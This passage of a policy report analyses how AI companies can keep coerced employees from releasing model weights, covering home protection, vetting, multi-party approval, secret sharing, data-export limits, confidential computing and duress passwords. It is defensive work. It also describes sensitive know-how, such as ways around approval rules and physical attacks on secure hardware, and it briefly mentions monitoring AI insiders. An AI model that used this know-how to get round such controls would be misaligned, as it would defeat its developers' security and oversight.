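That response needs a team that employees can reach at night and that can act without their manager's permission. At SL4, RAND also wants staff to know how to report outside the company, for instance to the FBI when a senior official is involved. Employees with relatives in a hostile country also need assurance that the company will not contact authorities there without first asking how that might affect the family.

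### Homes, families and travel

RAND's benchmarks first include personal protection at SL5, even though RAND says minor criminals can make a credible threat. The last column below is a judgement about each set of measures.

| Level | Main measures aimed at staff | Help for an honest employee under threat |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Security training and practice phishing messages | Little |
| SL3 | Background checks for everyone, six-monthly screening for people with access, training to recognise approaches, a reporting programme | Some, if staff trust the people who receive reports |
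| SL4 | A reliability programme like the nuclear one, integrity tests, a route for reporting outside the company | Some, if the threat lasts long enough for others to notice |
| SL5 | Guards, counterintelligence support and other protection for senior officials and people with access to sensitive material | Direct protection |

The detailed lists in Appendix B include no protection for employees' homes at any earlier security level. The cameras, guards and locks at SL2 and SL3 are for offices and data centres. The SL5 entry does not mention relatives either.

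Cost may explain part of this. At an invented price of $50 an hour, one guard at one home around the clock would cost $438,000 a year, and guarding 40 homes would cost about $17.5 million. A company may also think that requiring approval by several people, as the benchmarks do from SL3 up, gives attackers less to gain from threats, but the murders of cryptocurrency holders show that this can do little to protect the staff themselves.

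Most useful protection costs far less than a permanent guard. If good doors, alarms, a security survey and help with hiding an address cost $20,000 per household, protecting 40 households would cost $800,000. RAND's benchmarks would allow a company to offer these measures at SL3 and keep guards for people who have received a threat.

Northern Ireland has long protected people at home when their jobs put them at risk. Its Home Protection Scheme pays for security at the homes of people in certain public roles, such as judges and police officers, when the threat to them is serious enough. Under another scheme, the public housing authority can buy a home if the police certify that its owner is in danger there. The schemes lack good data on how many attacks they prevented, but they show that an institution can move a threatened family quickly without making the family sell its house first. An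 AI company could do much the same with a stock of rented flats.

Hiding employees' home addresses costs little but is only partly effective. In 2024, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested services that remove personal details from people-search websites. The paid services removed about a third of the listings within four months, while requests that volunteers sent on their own removed about 70 per cent. Since 2026, Californians have been able to send a single deletion request to every data broker registered with the state, but this doesn't remove addresses from property records or old leaks. It is therefore worth removing an employee's details before they become a keyholder, and repeating the process afterwards.

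Companies also hold sensitive details about their own staff. In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to attend meetings there. A member of the Saudi royal family had allegedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, so the case looks like recruitment rather than coercion. Companies still have reason to keep travel plans and home addresses out of company-wide search tools, because someone can now use those tools to gather in minutes information that once took weeks of surveillance.

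Travel rules work best when they are the same for every keyholder. If the company lends travellers clean devices and suspends their access during a trip, anyone who is detained has nothing to hand over. The company can also agree on a check-in time with each traveller and restore access only after someone has spoken to them in person after the trip. A ban on visiting certain countries would be harder to justify because it would cut some employees off from their parents, and anyone who went anyway would have a secret that a coercer could use.

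Guards can be a weak point too. They learn who comes and goes, so a company has good reason to vet them, pay them decently and include them in the reporting scheme. The American Prospect reports that security guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over pay, and quotes a union leader asking who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic advised its employees to work from home, but an employee sent home for safety may be less well protected there than in the office.

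### Foreign relatives, debt and discrimination

A company has reason to ask employees about foreign relatives, because a state can threaten only the relatives it can reach and the company cannot help a family it doesn't know about. US officials deciding on a security clearance consider how close a foreign relationship is and which country is involved, and they can accept the risk. They also consider debt, though debt has more to do with bribery than with threats.

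The objection to such screening is that it punishes people for where their parents live and makes them less willing to talk. Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), after a US government campaign against Chinese espionage had led to many prosecutions of academics. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. The survey did not ask about reporting threats, but someone who already feels under suspicion is unlikely to tell a security office that Chinese officials have visited their mother.

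American law also limits how private companies may vet staff. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance. A company cannot use that exception merely because it considers a job sensitive. Immigration law stops most employers from rejecting many permanent residents and refugees for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. California restricts the use of credit reports in hiring, except for some jobs that involve trade secrets. That exception may well cover keyholders. In Britain, the Equality Act prohibits discrimination by nationality or national origin, and data protection law requires employers to show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

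A company can avoid much of the conflict by basing protection on each person's role. Every keyholder gets the same home security, travel rules and monitoring because of their access, regardless of citizenship. The NPSA similarly advises employers to assess insider risk role by role. Keyholders could then choose to tell a support team about vulnerable relatives, and the company would bar that team from sharing the information with anyone who decides on hiring or promotion.

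Extra suspicion can backfire even when the suspected group is at greater risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 40 keyholders have close relatives in a hostile state, and each of them is five times as likely as a colleague to receive a threat. Of every 80 threats, 50 would reach this group and 30 would reach the others. If everyone reports 60 per cent of threats, the company hears of 48. If special scrutiny halves reporting among the ten, the company hears of only 33, and the scrutiny would have to uncover 15 of the 35 threats that the ten conceal to make up the difference. It would not help with threats to the other 30 keyholders.

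Equal treatment still allows some differences. A company might reasonably offer more help to an engineer whose brother cannot leave another country, or let that engineer give up a keyholder role without losing pay or harming their career. Taking the role away against the engineer's wishes would be much closer to discrimination, and colleagues in the same position would learn not to mention their families.

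### What AI companies do in late 2026

AI companies have expanded their security teams quickly. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and the chip company Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. A former Secret Service agent said demand for experienced people exceeded supply.

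Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that a former FBI official has run its corporate security since August 2025. The company has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separates public meeting rooms from private ones. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that it has also installed fingerprint scanners. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs and says it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

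Restricted areas make employees who cannot enter them less useful to a coercer, but they do not protect employees who can. Employees at OpenAI had wide access to information for years. People familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, AsiaOne reports. OpenAI says it keeps model weights and its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. In August 2026 it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

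The job adverts suggest that companies mainly want people who can find culprits. Huxiu describes an OpenAI job for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience, a US security clearance and skill with systems that track data leaving the company and unusual user behaviour. Someone with that background might recognise coercion sooner than a manager. But supporting a frightened family takes other skills, which kidnap consultants and victim-support workers are more likely to have. There appears to be no public account of how OpenAI or Anthropic protects employees' relatives, though both would have good reason to keep such arrangements private.

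More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society helped to set the agenda in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The agenda includes personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, but their list of the ten most important areas leaves out vetting and includes two technical protections for weights.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) address coercion more directly in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They want companies to tell regulators whether staff are trained to recognise coercion, and whether employees who think someone is targeting them can report it confidentially. Companies would send the answers in a confidential annex, because details of their defences could help a malicious insider.

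They also count a low number of flagged employees, alongside thorough vetting and strong deterrence, as evidence that a company is safe. A low number could mislead a regulator about coercion, since a company whose staff are afraid to come forward would have one too. Practice approaches would be a better test. If the security team makes 50 of them and staff report 45, a regulator learns more about the reporting scheme than it would from a year without any reports.

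## Making sure no one employee can release the weights

Even a good reporting scheme will miss some threats. A company therefore also needs systems that prevent a keyholder from delivering the weights even if they do everything a coercer demands. Banks tried this with dual control, which requires two people to act together, but the Northern Bank robbers defeated it by taking two families hostage. An AI company can go further, because hardware can check each step of a transfer, slow it down and keep people from handling the weights at all.

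### The steps of an authorised copy

Companies sometimes have good reasons to copy weights, such as opening a new data centre. At SL3, RAND wants several people to approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The company also fixes the number of copies in advance. The table shows how one such copy moves through the system, combining RAND's benchmarks with other sensible precautions.

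| Step | What a coerced person could do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Request: an engineer names the model, destination and reason | Request a copy the company doesn't need | A list of planned copies and destinations that the engineer cannot change |
| Approval: several people confirm the request | Approve it despite having doubts | More approvers, picked at random from a larger group |
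| Waiting period | Stay silent | Notices to people outside the group, any of whom can cancel |
| Key release: the destination receives the means to decrypt the file | Try to send the key elsewhere | A device that releases the key only in a form the approved machines can open |
| Transfer | Divert the file or make another copy | Encryption throughout and a limit on outgoing data |
| Logging | Alter the record | Logs that no one can edit and that a separate team reads |

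The device in the fourth row is a hardware security module, which is tamper-resistant and uses a cryptographic key without revealing it. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the key inside the module. To authorise a copy, the module encrypts the key so that only the destination's hardware can decrypt it. A threatened engineer could hand over the encrypted file, but it would be useless without the key, which no employee has ever seen.

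The request and approval steps are harder to secure because they depend on human judgement. Suppose a threatened engineer submits a false request 60 per cent of the time, and two unthreatened approvers each pass 95 per cent of requests that look routine. The approvers then reduce the attack's chance of success only from 60 to 54 per cent (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95). They help much more if they check each request against a plan that the engineer did not write.

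Anthropic described a two-person rule for critical systems in 2023. Under the rule, no one has permanent access, and an employee who needs it must ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. By 2025 Anthropic had automated this process for model weights. The employee uses a physical security key and states a reason, a second person authorises the request, and the permission expires automatically. This should work well against a hacker with one stolen login. A coerced employee is more dangerous because they know which reasons their colleagues find convincing.

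Anthropic's 2025 report lists coercing employees among the attacks the company considered. But it puts "sophisticated insiders", the group that includes keyholders, out of scope, so Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards would withstand a coerced keyholder.

### Splitting a key and requiring approvals

A company can split a key among several people, or keep it whole and require several people to approve its use. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key, called secret sharing. It divides the key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

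When *k* is 2, the method works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the company wants any two of three custodians to be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, here 3, and calculates 7 + 3*x* for each custodian. It then divides each result by 11 and keeps only the remainder.

| Custodian (*x*) | 7 + 3*x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
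| 3 | 16 | 5 |

Custodians 1 and 2 can recover the secret together. Their shares are 10 and 2. Because counting returns to 0 after 10, it takes three steps to get from 10 to 2, so the slope is 3. Going back three from custodian 1's share gives 7, the value at *x* = 0, which is the secret. Custodian 1 alone knows only one point on the line, and each of the 11 possible secrets fits that point with some slope. A gang that gets one share therefore learns nothing about the secret, no matter what it does to the custodian. For a larger *k*, the company uses a curve instead of a line. Real keys are numbers with more than 70 digits.

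Secret sharing protects a key only while it is in pieces. Once the custodians combine their shares, the whole key exists on some machine, and anyone who controls that machine could keep a copy and use it again. A former custodian's share also keeps working until the company changes the key or issues new shares and destroys enough of the old ones, so a gang could have reason to threaten someone who left years ago.

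With an approval rule, the key stays inside the security module, which uses it only after *k* people have signed the same request. Each signature covers one copy to one destination and soon expires, so a coerced approver can't give away anything reusable. However, someone can usually change the rule. Secret sharing avoids this weakness because no administrator can rebuild a key from too few shares. A company could use approvals for ordinary copies and secret sharing for the backup of the module's own key, which it should rarely need.

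### Choosing how many people must agree

Suppose each approver would yield to a threat with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and is unavailable one day in ten. The table compares four rules.

| Approvals needed | Enough approvers available | Attack succeeds if refusals stay secret | Attack succeeds if the first refusal stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 65% | 36% |
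| 3 of 3 | 73% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 68% | 22% |

If each threatened person has a 0.6 chance of yielding, the chance that all three approvers yield under the three-of-three rule is 0.6³, or 0.216. Adding two spare approvers makes the system far more reliable, but an attacker who can threaten all five then needs only three to yield, which is slightly more likely than one person yielding when that person could act alone. If the first refusal brings help, the spares no longer benefit the attacker. Spare approvers are therefore safe only in a company where people who refuse also report the threat, perhaps through a covert alarm during the approval itself.

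These figures assume the approvers decide independently. If one threat applies to all three, such as a gang holding a child they all know, they may all yield or all refuse. The chance of success then returns to 60 per cent, and the second and third approvals add no protection. If the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding such a threat, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.216, or about 41 per cent.

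Approvers are more independent if they work in different teams, don't share transport and don't all have relatives under the same government's control. Putting them in different countries may help too, but it brings other risks. The US standards agency NIST advises organisations to rotate approval duties to reduce collusion. Rotation also makes it harder for an attacker to know whom to threaten.

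### Transfer limits and delays

Copying 2 terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours (16 trillion bits divided by 100 million bits per second is 160,000 seconds). That delay helps only if someone is watching. If a company reads security alerts only in office hours, they go unread for 63 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, long enough for a thief to copy the whole model. If a team on duty day and night cuts the connection within an hour, the thief gets at most 45 gigabytes, or about 2 per cent of the model.

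The thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND notes that compressed versions of models can work well and that part of a model might be dangerous by itself. It advises companies to assume the usable size is at most a tenth of the stored size. The table therefore also gives times for 200 gigabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
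| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's cap for an isolated network at SL5) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (RAND's example at SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month (RAND's example of one researcher's quota at SL3) | 167 years | 17 years |

For a model of this size, the SL5 cap looks looser than the SL4 one. But SL5 includes all the SL4 controls, and several people must review anything that leaves the isolated network. The researcher's quota matters most for coercion, because someone who threatens a single researcher could not get a useful copy in the time a threat is likely to last, even if nobody noticed the attempt. RAND suggests giving quotas to no more than about 50 accounts, because 50 accounts could together release 50 gigabytes a month.

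RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on how much data a system can send out. Some thought the limits would be very effective and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. Much depends on what the system does. A researcher can read only so much in a day, but a public chatbot has to send out huge amounts of text. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits a day. That is about 375 gigabytes a month, far above the SL5 cap.

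For public services, RAND recommends developing a device similar to a hardware security module that would hold the weights themselves. It could run and adjust the model but never output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data in 2025 and expected them eventually to make it very hard to steal weights before anyone noticed. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, the company enforces these limits in its network, but SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware. A network administrator who is threatened may be able to raise a software limit, but no setting can make a cable carry more data than its physical capacity allows.

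A waiting period before copying begins causes little disruption if the company planned the copy months ahead, even if the wait lasts the several days that the cryptocurrency cases suggest are needed.

### Confidential computing and physical access

Encryption normally protects data in storage and during transfer, but a computer has to decrypt weights to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operators cannot read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step. RAND sets three conditions: the hardware must resist physical attack, the key must never leave the protected area, and only code that the company has audited and signed may run there. That code may output the model's answers but not its weights.

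If a system met these conditions, coercing many of the keyholders would no longer get an attacker the weights. An administrator could restart the machine, change its settings or read its disk without seeing the decrypted weights. But someone still decides which code to sign. As Nevo points out in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, confidential computing does not protect against the people who set up the system. A company should therefore treat anyone who can sign code as a keyholder and require several signatures.

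Current confidential-computing products don't fully meet the condition on physical attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats these products are meant to withstand. In 2025, university researchers published several such attacks that let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets its hardware was supposed to protect.

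A data-centre technician has the physical access these attacks require, and may not need a company login or approval to reach a machine. Many technicians work for cloud providers, so the AI company may not know who they are, let alone whether anyone has threatened them. A coerced technician would probably also need equipment and instructions from someone with expertise, so a state is more likely to use this method than an ordinary gang.

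The main protection is never letting technicians work alone. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems, and a continuous escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance. It also calls for shielded racks and for chips that detect tampering and might erase their secrets in response. RAND adds frequent device inspections at SL5. A company can also withhold keys from any machine that goes offline unexpectedly until someone has examined it. But a second technician can fail in the same ways as a second approver, particularly if the two technicians always work the same shift.

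### The dispute over the number of keyholders

Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. He argued that no chief executive could be 98 per cent sure of each of 50 employees. Even if each had only a 2 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of the 50 would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The 2 per cent is an illustrative figure that covers bribery and ideology as well as extortion.

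The same arithmetic can be used to compare cutting the number of people with requiring more of them to act together.

| Who can release the weights | Chance that enough people would yield |
|---|---|
| Any one of 200 | 98% |
| Any one of 50 | 64% |
| Any one of 20 | 33% |
| Any two of 50 | 26% |

Requiring two people out of 50 works slightly better than cutting the group to 20. The last figure is probably too high if an attacker approaches employees separately, because the attacker would have to find both of the people who would yield. It is too low if one threat could work on several people. A company can also require two people and cut the group, which leaves it fewer households to protect.

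Differences in the kind of access people have help to explain why RAND's experts disagreed about reducing the number of people with access to the low tens. The case for this limit is strong where each person can read and copy the full weights, but much weaker where people can only send questions to the model or run code whose output the system limits. Opponents also rightly noted that model developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who study a model's inner workings all need some form of access.

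RAND's SL3 benchmark sets a separate limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies. This seems better than a single limit. The 20 people who can make copies need the most protection, and even they should not be able to act alone.

### Ways around the approval rule

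An approval rule is only as strong as the easiest way around it. If five people must approve a copy but one administrator can create new approver accounts, that administrator can release the weights alone. The same is true of anyone who can reset a colleague's security key, change the module's settings or replace the software that counts approvals. Changing the rule should therefore take at least as many people as approving a copy. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect, so that others can see and block them.

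Emergency access is a particular danger because companies often let an engineer bypass normal approvals during an outage, and a coercer could order a keyholder to declare an emergency. RAND says it is critical that nobody can bypass multi-party authorisation for security-related code, and at SL5 the rules apply even when the system is down. In 2025 Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps.

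Most emergencies don't require anyone to send weights out of the company. A company can let one engineer stop a transfer, shut down a machine or restart a service from an existing copy, while still requiring full approval to make a new copy. A coerced engineer could then cause an outage, which the company can repair.

A coerced employee could tell an AI agent that works with their permissions to do in minutes what would otherwise take days, leaving colleagues less time to notice. Companies can give each agent its own identity, with narrower permissions than the employee's, and require a person with a physical key to approve any export. An agent should never count as an approver if the person making the request can instruct it.

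AI can also help check requests, since it has no family to threaten and can read every request at any hour. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so using three as reviewers may be little better than using one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by both human and AI insiders.

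### Sabotage during training

Sabotage doesn't require transferring the weights, so a company has to guard against it by controlling changes to code, data and stored copies. RAND's rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code helps, and so does its advice to compare running software regularly with a trusted reference copy. But a reviewer may miss a subtle change, especially one a skilled colleague has designed to look harmless.

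The SL5 draft allows only tested and signed code on systems with direct access to the weights, and nobody can write and run code on them interactively. Outside those systems, AI models can run research experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code. A saboteur would therefore find it easier to corrupt research results than the weights. The draft also requires companies to screen outside data for malicious content, though Thiergart and colleagues say the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Screening would also miss data that a coerced employee altered afterward.

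Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had replaced or altered the weights after the company approved them, but not that someone had corrupted the training before then. To detect corrupted training, a separate team could repeat parts of the training from saved copies and look for unexplained differences. The company would also need older copies that no single person can delete.

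### Costs and recovery

The time spent on approvals depends on how often people need them. If a company makes 200 full copies of the weights a year and two approvers spend 15 minutes each on every copy, approvals take 100 hours. If 300 researchers each needed a 15-minute approval from one colleague four times a day, over 230 working days, approvals would take 69,000 hours, the equivalent of almost 40 full-time employees. Approvers who received that many requests would also soon stop reading them carefully. It makes more sense to reserve approvals for rare and dangerous actions and let researchers do everyday work through interfaces that cannot release the weights.

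Stronger isolation is much more burdensome. The SL5 draft requires each protected system that holds weights to be in a single building, and large transfers between buildings to go by encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Couriers could also be coerced, so they should not be able to decrypt what they carry.

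The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a collaboration with AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the same level. Both plans allow time to build secure facilities and develop new chips, which a company cannot do in the weeks after a threat.

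Anthropic's experience suggests that the obstacles are serious but can be overcome. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring how much productivity was lost, but the public roadmap gives no figure. The prototype did not focus on equally strong physical security, so it provides little evidence about the risk from coerced technicians. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting weights will hurt productivity less than protecting research know-how, because a company can keep weights in one place but its researchers need to talk to one another.

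Strong controls also make it easier to lose the weights by accident. If all three custodians must take part, the death of one or the loss of one share makes the key unrecoverable. A coercer who wanted to harm the company could cause the same loss by forcing one custodian to destroy their share. When recovery requires *k* of *n* custodians, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. That is one person under a three-of-three rule and three under a three-of-five rule.

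At SL5, RAND accepts the risk of permanent loss and allows no other way to recover a key. A coercer therefore has no recovery administrator to threaten, but a mistake could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A three-of-five rule for the backup key, with shares kept in separate places and tested regularly, seems a reasonable compromise for most companies. The tests should use a dummy key, so that the real one never has to exist outside the security module.

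## Duress signals

Delays and approval rules give defenders time to respond, but that time is wasted if nobody knows an employee is in danger, as happened at the Northern Bank. A duress signal is a covert sign, such as a special password, that the user is acting under threat. It lets them ask for help while appearing to obey.

A duress signal is most useful when a coercer is watching the employee or holding a relative, and expects a result within hours or days. An employee under a standing threat can usually talk privately to the company's support team, and can explain far more that way than with a code. A signal also does little to help relatives whose own government is making the threat.

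### From the signal to the hostages' return

A company that introduces a duress password must also decide what its systems do when an employee enters it, who responds, and who looks after the employee afterwards. A complete arrangement would have seven steps.

1. The keyholder sets up the signal in person and in private, and practises using it.
2. Under threat, the keyholder gives the signal while logging in or approving a copy of the weights.
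3. The screen shows what it would show anyone: the system has accepted the request and the usual waiting period has begun.
4. Out of sight, the system blocks the copy and every other sensitive use of the keyholder's access. Neither the keyholder nor any single colleague can lift the block.
5. A response team, on duty day and night, checks the alarm without alerting the coercer and calls the police unit that handles kidnappings.
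6. The police decide how to find and free the hostages. The company gives them information and keeps the delay looking ordinary.
7. When everyone is safe, the company replaces the keyholder's codes and credentials and supports the family for as long as they need it.

*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008), the most systematic analysis of these codes, distinguishes the response, which the user and the attacker can both see, from the reaction, which neither can see, such as a silent alarm. Steps 3 and 4 correspond to this distinction. A system that raises the alarm correctly can still endanger the user if it shows an unusual message.

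If users can obtain or reset a panic password remotely, a coercer can force them to do so. For serious threats, Clark and Hengartner therefore see no alternative to setting passwords in person, in a controlled place where no coercer is present.

### Panic passwords and informed attackers

In the most familiar design, the user has a normal password and a panic password, and both appear to work. Clark and Hengartner test this design against an attacker who knows how the system works, can watch what the victim types, can demand more than one login, and can take the choice of password away from the victim. They find it secure only in a narrow set of circumstances.

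A panic password works best when any alarm would ruin the attacker's plan, as it would for a burglar who could not get away before the police came. Even if the attacker demands both the normal and the panic password and picks one at random, the alarm goes off half the time. With four panic passwords and one normal one, the chance would be 80 per cent, but the user would have more codes to remember and confuse.

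Two passwords protect much less against an attacker who doesn't mind an alarm as long as one login succeeds. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone uses two different valid passwords within a short period. The lock has to last longer than the attacker can stay, and it has to work the same way whichever password came first, or it would reveal which one was real. It also locks out an honest user who mixes up the two passwords, and it doesn't protect against someone who can keep up the pressure for months.

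To counter such a patient attacker, they propose an almost unlimited supply of panic passwords. The real password consists of five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words raise a silent alarm. Anything else produces an ordinary error message. A frightened user can keep inventing panic passwords, and many typos would produce a non-word and so trigger only the error message. But a user who misremembers one of the five words can raise the alarm without knowing it.

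Someone who wants model weights may well tolerate an alarm, since the company cannot take the weights back once they have left. A duress code also works only if the employee dares to use it. A duress signal should therefore add a warning to controls that would prevent a copy even if the employee obeyed the attacker completely.

Requiring approval from several people gives more of them a chance to signal duress. If each of three threatened approvers has a 50 per cent chance of signalling, and they decide independently, at least one will signal 87.5 per cent of the time. A single threat that frightens all three into silence removes most of this benefit.

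Clark and Hengartner called for user studies in 2008, but there appears to be no published study of how well people use panic passwords. *ARMOR* (2026), a proposal for protecting stored passwords, describes a hidden second account setting that would let the user in normally while raising a silent alarm. This is only a possible extension, and nobody has evaluated it.

### Hiding whether the victim obeyed

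In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson call an electronic voting system coercion-resistant if an attacker cannot feasibly find out whether a threatened voter complied. The attacker may order the voter to choose a particular candidate, not to vote, or to hand over the secret that authorises their vote. In the paper's design, the voter can hand over a fake secret. The system accepts votes cast with it but does not count them, and the voter can still vote with the real one.

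This protection works only if voters receive their real secret without the attacker interfering and can vote anonymously at some point. The work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters, so ten times as many voters means about 100 times as much work. That would be a serious problem in a national election but not for 40 keyholders.

The design still fits model weights badly, because a coercer can test a stolen file. A company could prepare a decoy model, but it would have to perform almost as well as the real one to pass a careful test, so losing it would be almost as bad. Clark and Hengartner ran into a similar problem with systems that return false data under duress. They found no general way to keep the data looking genuine through repeated logins, and left the problem open.

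Deniable encryption has the same weakness. It lets someone under pressure unlock a protected file or message so that it appears to contain something harmless. Juels and his co-authors note that deniable encryption does not solve coercion in voting, because an attacker can dictate some of the supposedly random choices in advance. It may suit a person whose secrets nobody knows about, but an AI company cannot plausibly deny that it has the weights of a model it sells.

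Other systems destroy access instead of hiding it. *pam_panic*, a Linux login module by Bandie, has a second password that erases the stored keys to an encrypted disk. A company with other copies of its data could tolerate losing one disk. But every mistaken use would erase the keys, and an attacker would probably notice the erasure, so this is a poor choice when a hostage's safety depends on keeping the alarm secret.

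### Secrets that people cannot reveal

A panic password works only if a frightened person is brave enough to use it. *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, 2012) describes an attempt to remove that choice by teaching people a password they did not consciously know. Participants played a computer game in which they pressed keys to catch falling circles. A sequence of 30 key presses kept recurring, and with practice they became better at it than at other sequences. To log in, a user plays again and must do better on the trained sequence than on others.

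Bojinov and his co-authors assume an attacker who questions the user and then tries to log in alone at a guarded entrance. *Chill-Pass* (Wolotsky, Husain and Choe, 2016) points out that their method does not protect a user whom the attacker forces to log in personally. A keyholder is more likely to face this second kind of attack. In *Implicit Passwords*, Schneier (2012) liked the direction of the research but called the system unrealistic because training takes 30 to 45 minutes and each login takes five or six.

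*Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (Gupta and Gao, 2010) describes a system meant to make a login fail when the user is afraid. It generates a cryptographic key from the user's voice and skin conductance, which changes under stress, so a frightened user should be physically unable to produce the right key. Gupta and Gao assume that attackers know this and so have no reason to threaten the user. They warn that the user could be in danger if attackers do not know.

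### What the experiments measured

Three other experiments deal with parts of the problem. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary people could use fake voting credentials. *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting* (Gupta, Ding and Gao, 2012) describes an experiment that put people under pressure to give up someone else's password. *Investigation of the Effect of Fear and Stress on Password Choice* (Fordyce, Green and Groß, 2020) looked at whether fear leads people to choose weaker passwords.

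| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result | Pressure applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merino and colleagues | 150 people in a Boston park, 120 of them offered fake credentials | Register, then cast a mock vote | 9 of the 92 who made a fake credential failed to vote with the real one | None |
| Bojinov and colleagues, same day | 35 people online | Perform better on the trained sequence | Test identified 25 | None |
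| The same, after one week | 32 | Same | 15 | None |
| The same, after two weeks | 80 | Same, with a test twice as long | 49 | None |
| Gupta and Gao | 39 students | Give skin readings while calm and while stressed | At one setting, 3.2% of stressed readings passed and 2.2% of calm ones failed | False accusation of having destroyed data |
| Gupta, Ding and Gao | 29 students | Keep another person's password secret | 4 gave it up | Rude demands and a threat to complain to a professor |
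| Fordyce and colleagues, fear experiment | 34 | Choose a password after frightening or happy videos | No significant difference in strength | Frightening videos |

The mock election is the best guide to ordinary mistakes. About 96 per cent of the people offered fake credentials understood them, but nine people, one in ten of those who made a fake credential, used the wrong credential minutes later under no threat. One had thrown the real credential away. The other eight had marked their credentials clearly, and the researchers could not explain their mistakes. At a company, the equivalent mistake would cause a false alarm. Merino and colleagues did not test whether people could still tell their credentials apart months later, when a keyholder would be more likely to need a code.

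The same study offers some evidence that training helps. Two groups of 30 used a registration machine that the researchers had rigged to steal the real credential. In the group that had seen a video explaining how to recognise a hacked machine, 14 people reported the problem to staff, compared with three in the other group. Staff who learn a duress code will probably also use it better if someone tells them plainly what it is for.

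On these results, the hidden-password method is too unreliable for everyday use. If 40 keyholders did as well as the first group, about 11 would fail the test on the day they trained. After two weeks, the failure rate was 39 per cent even with the longer test. Bojinov and colleagues expected longer training to improve these results.

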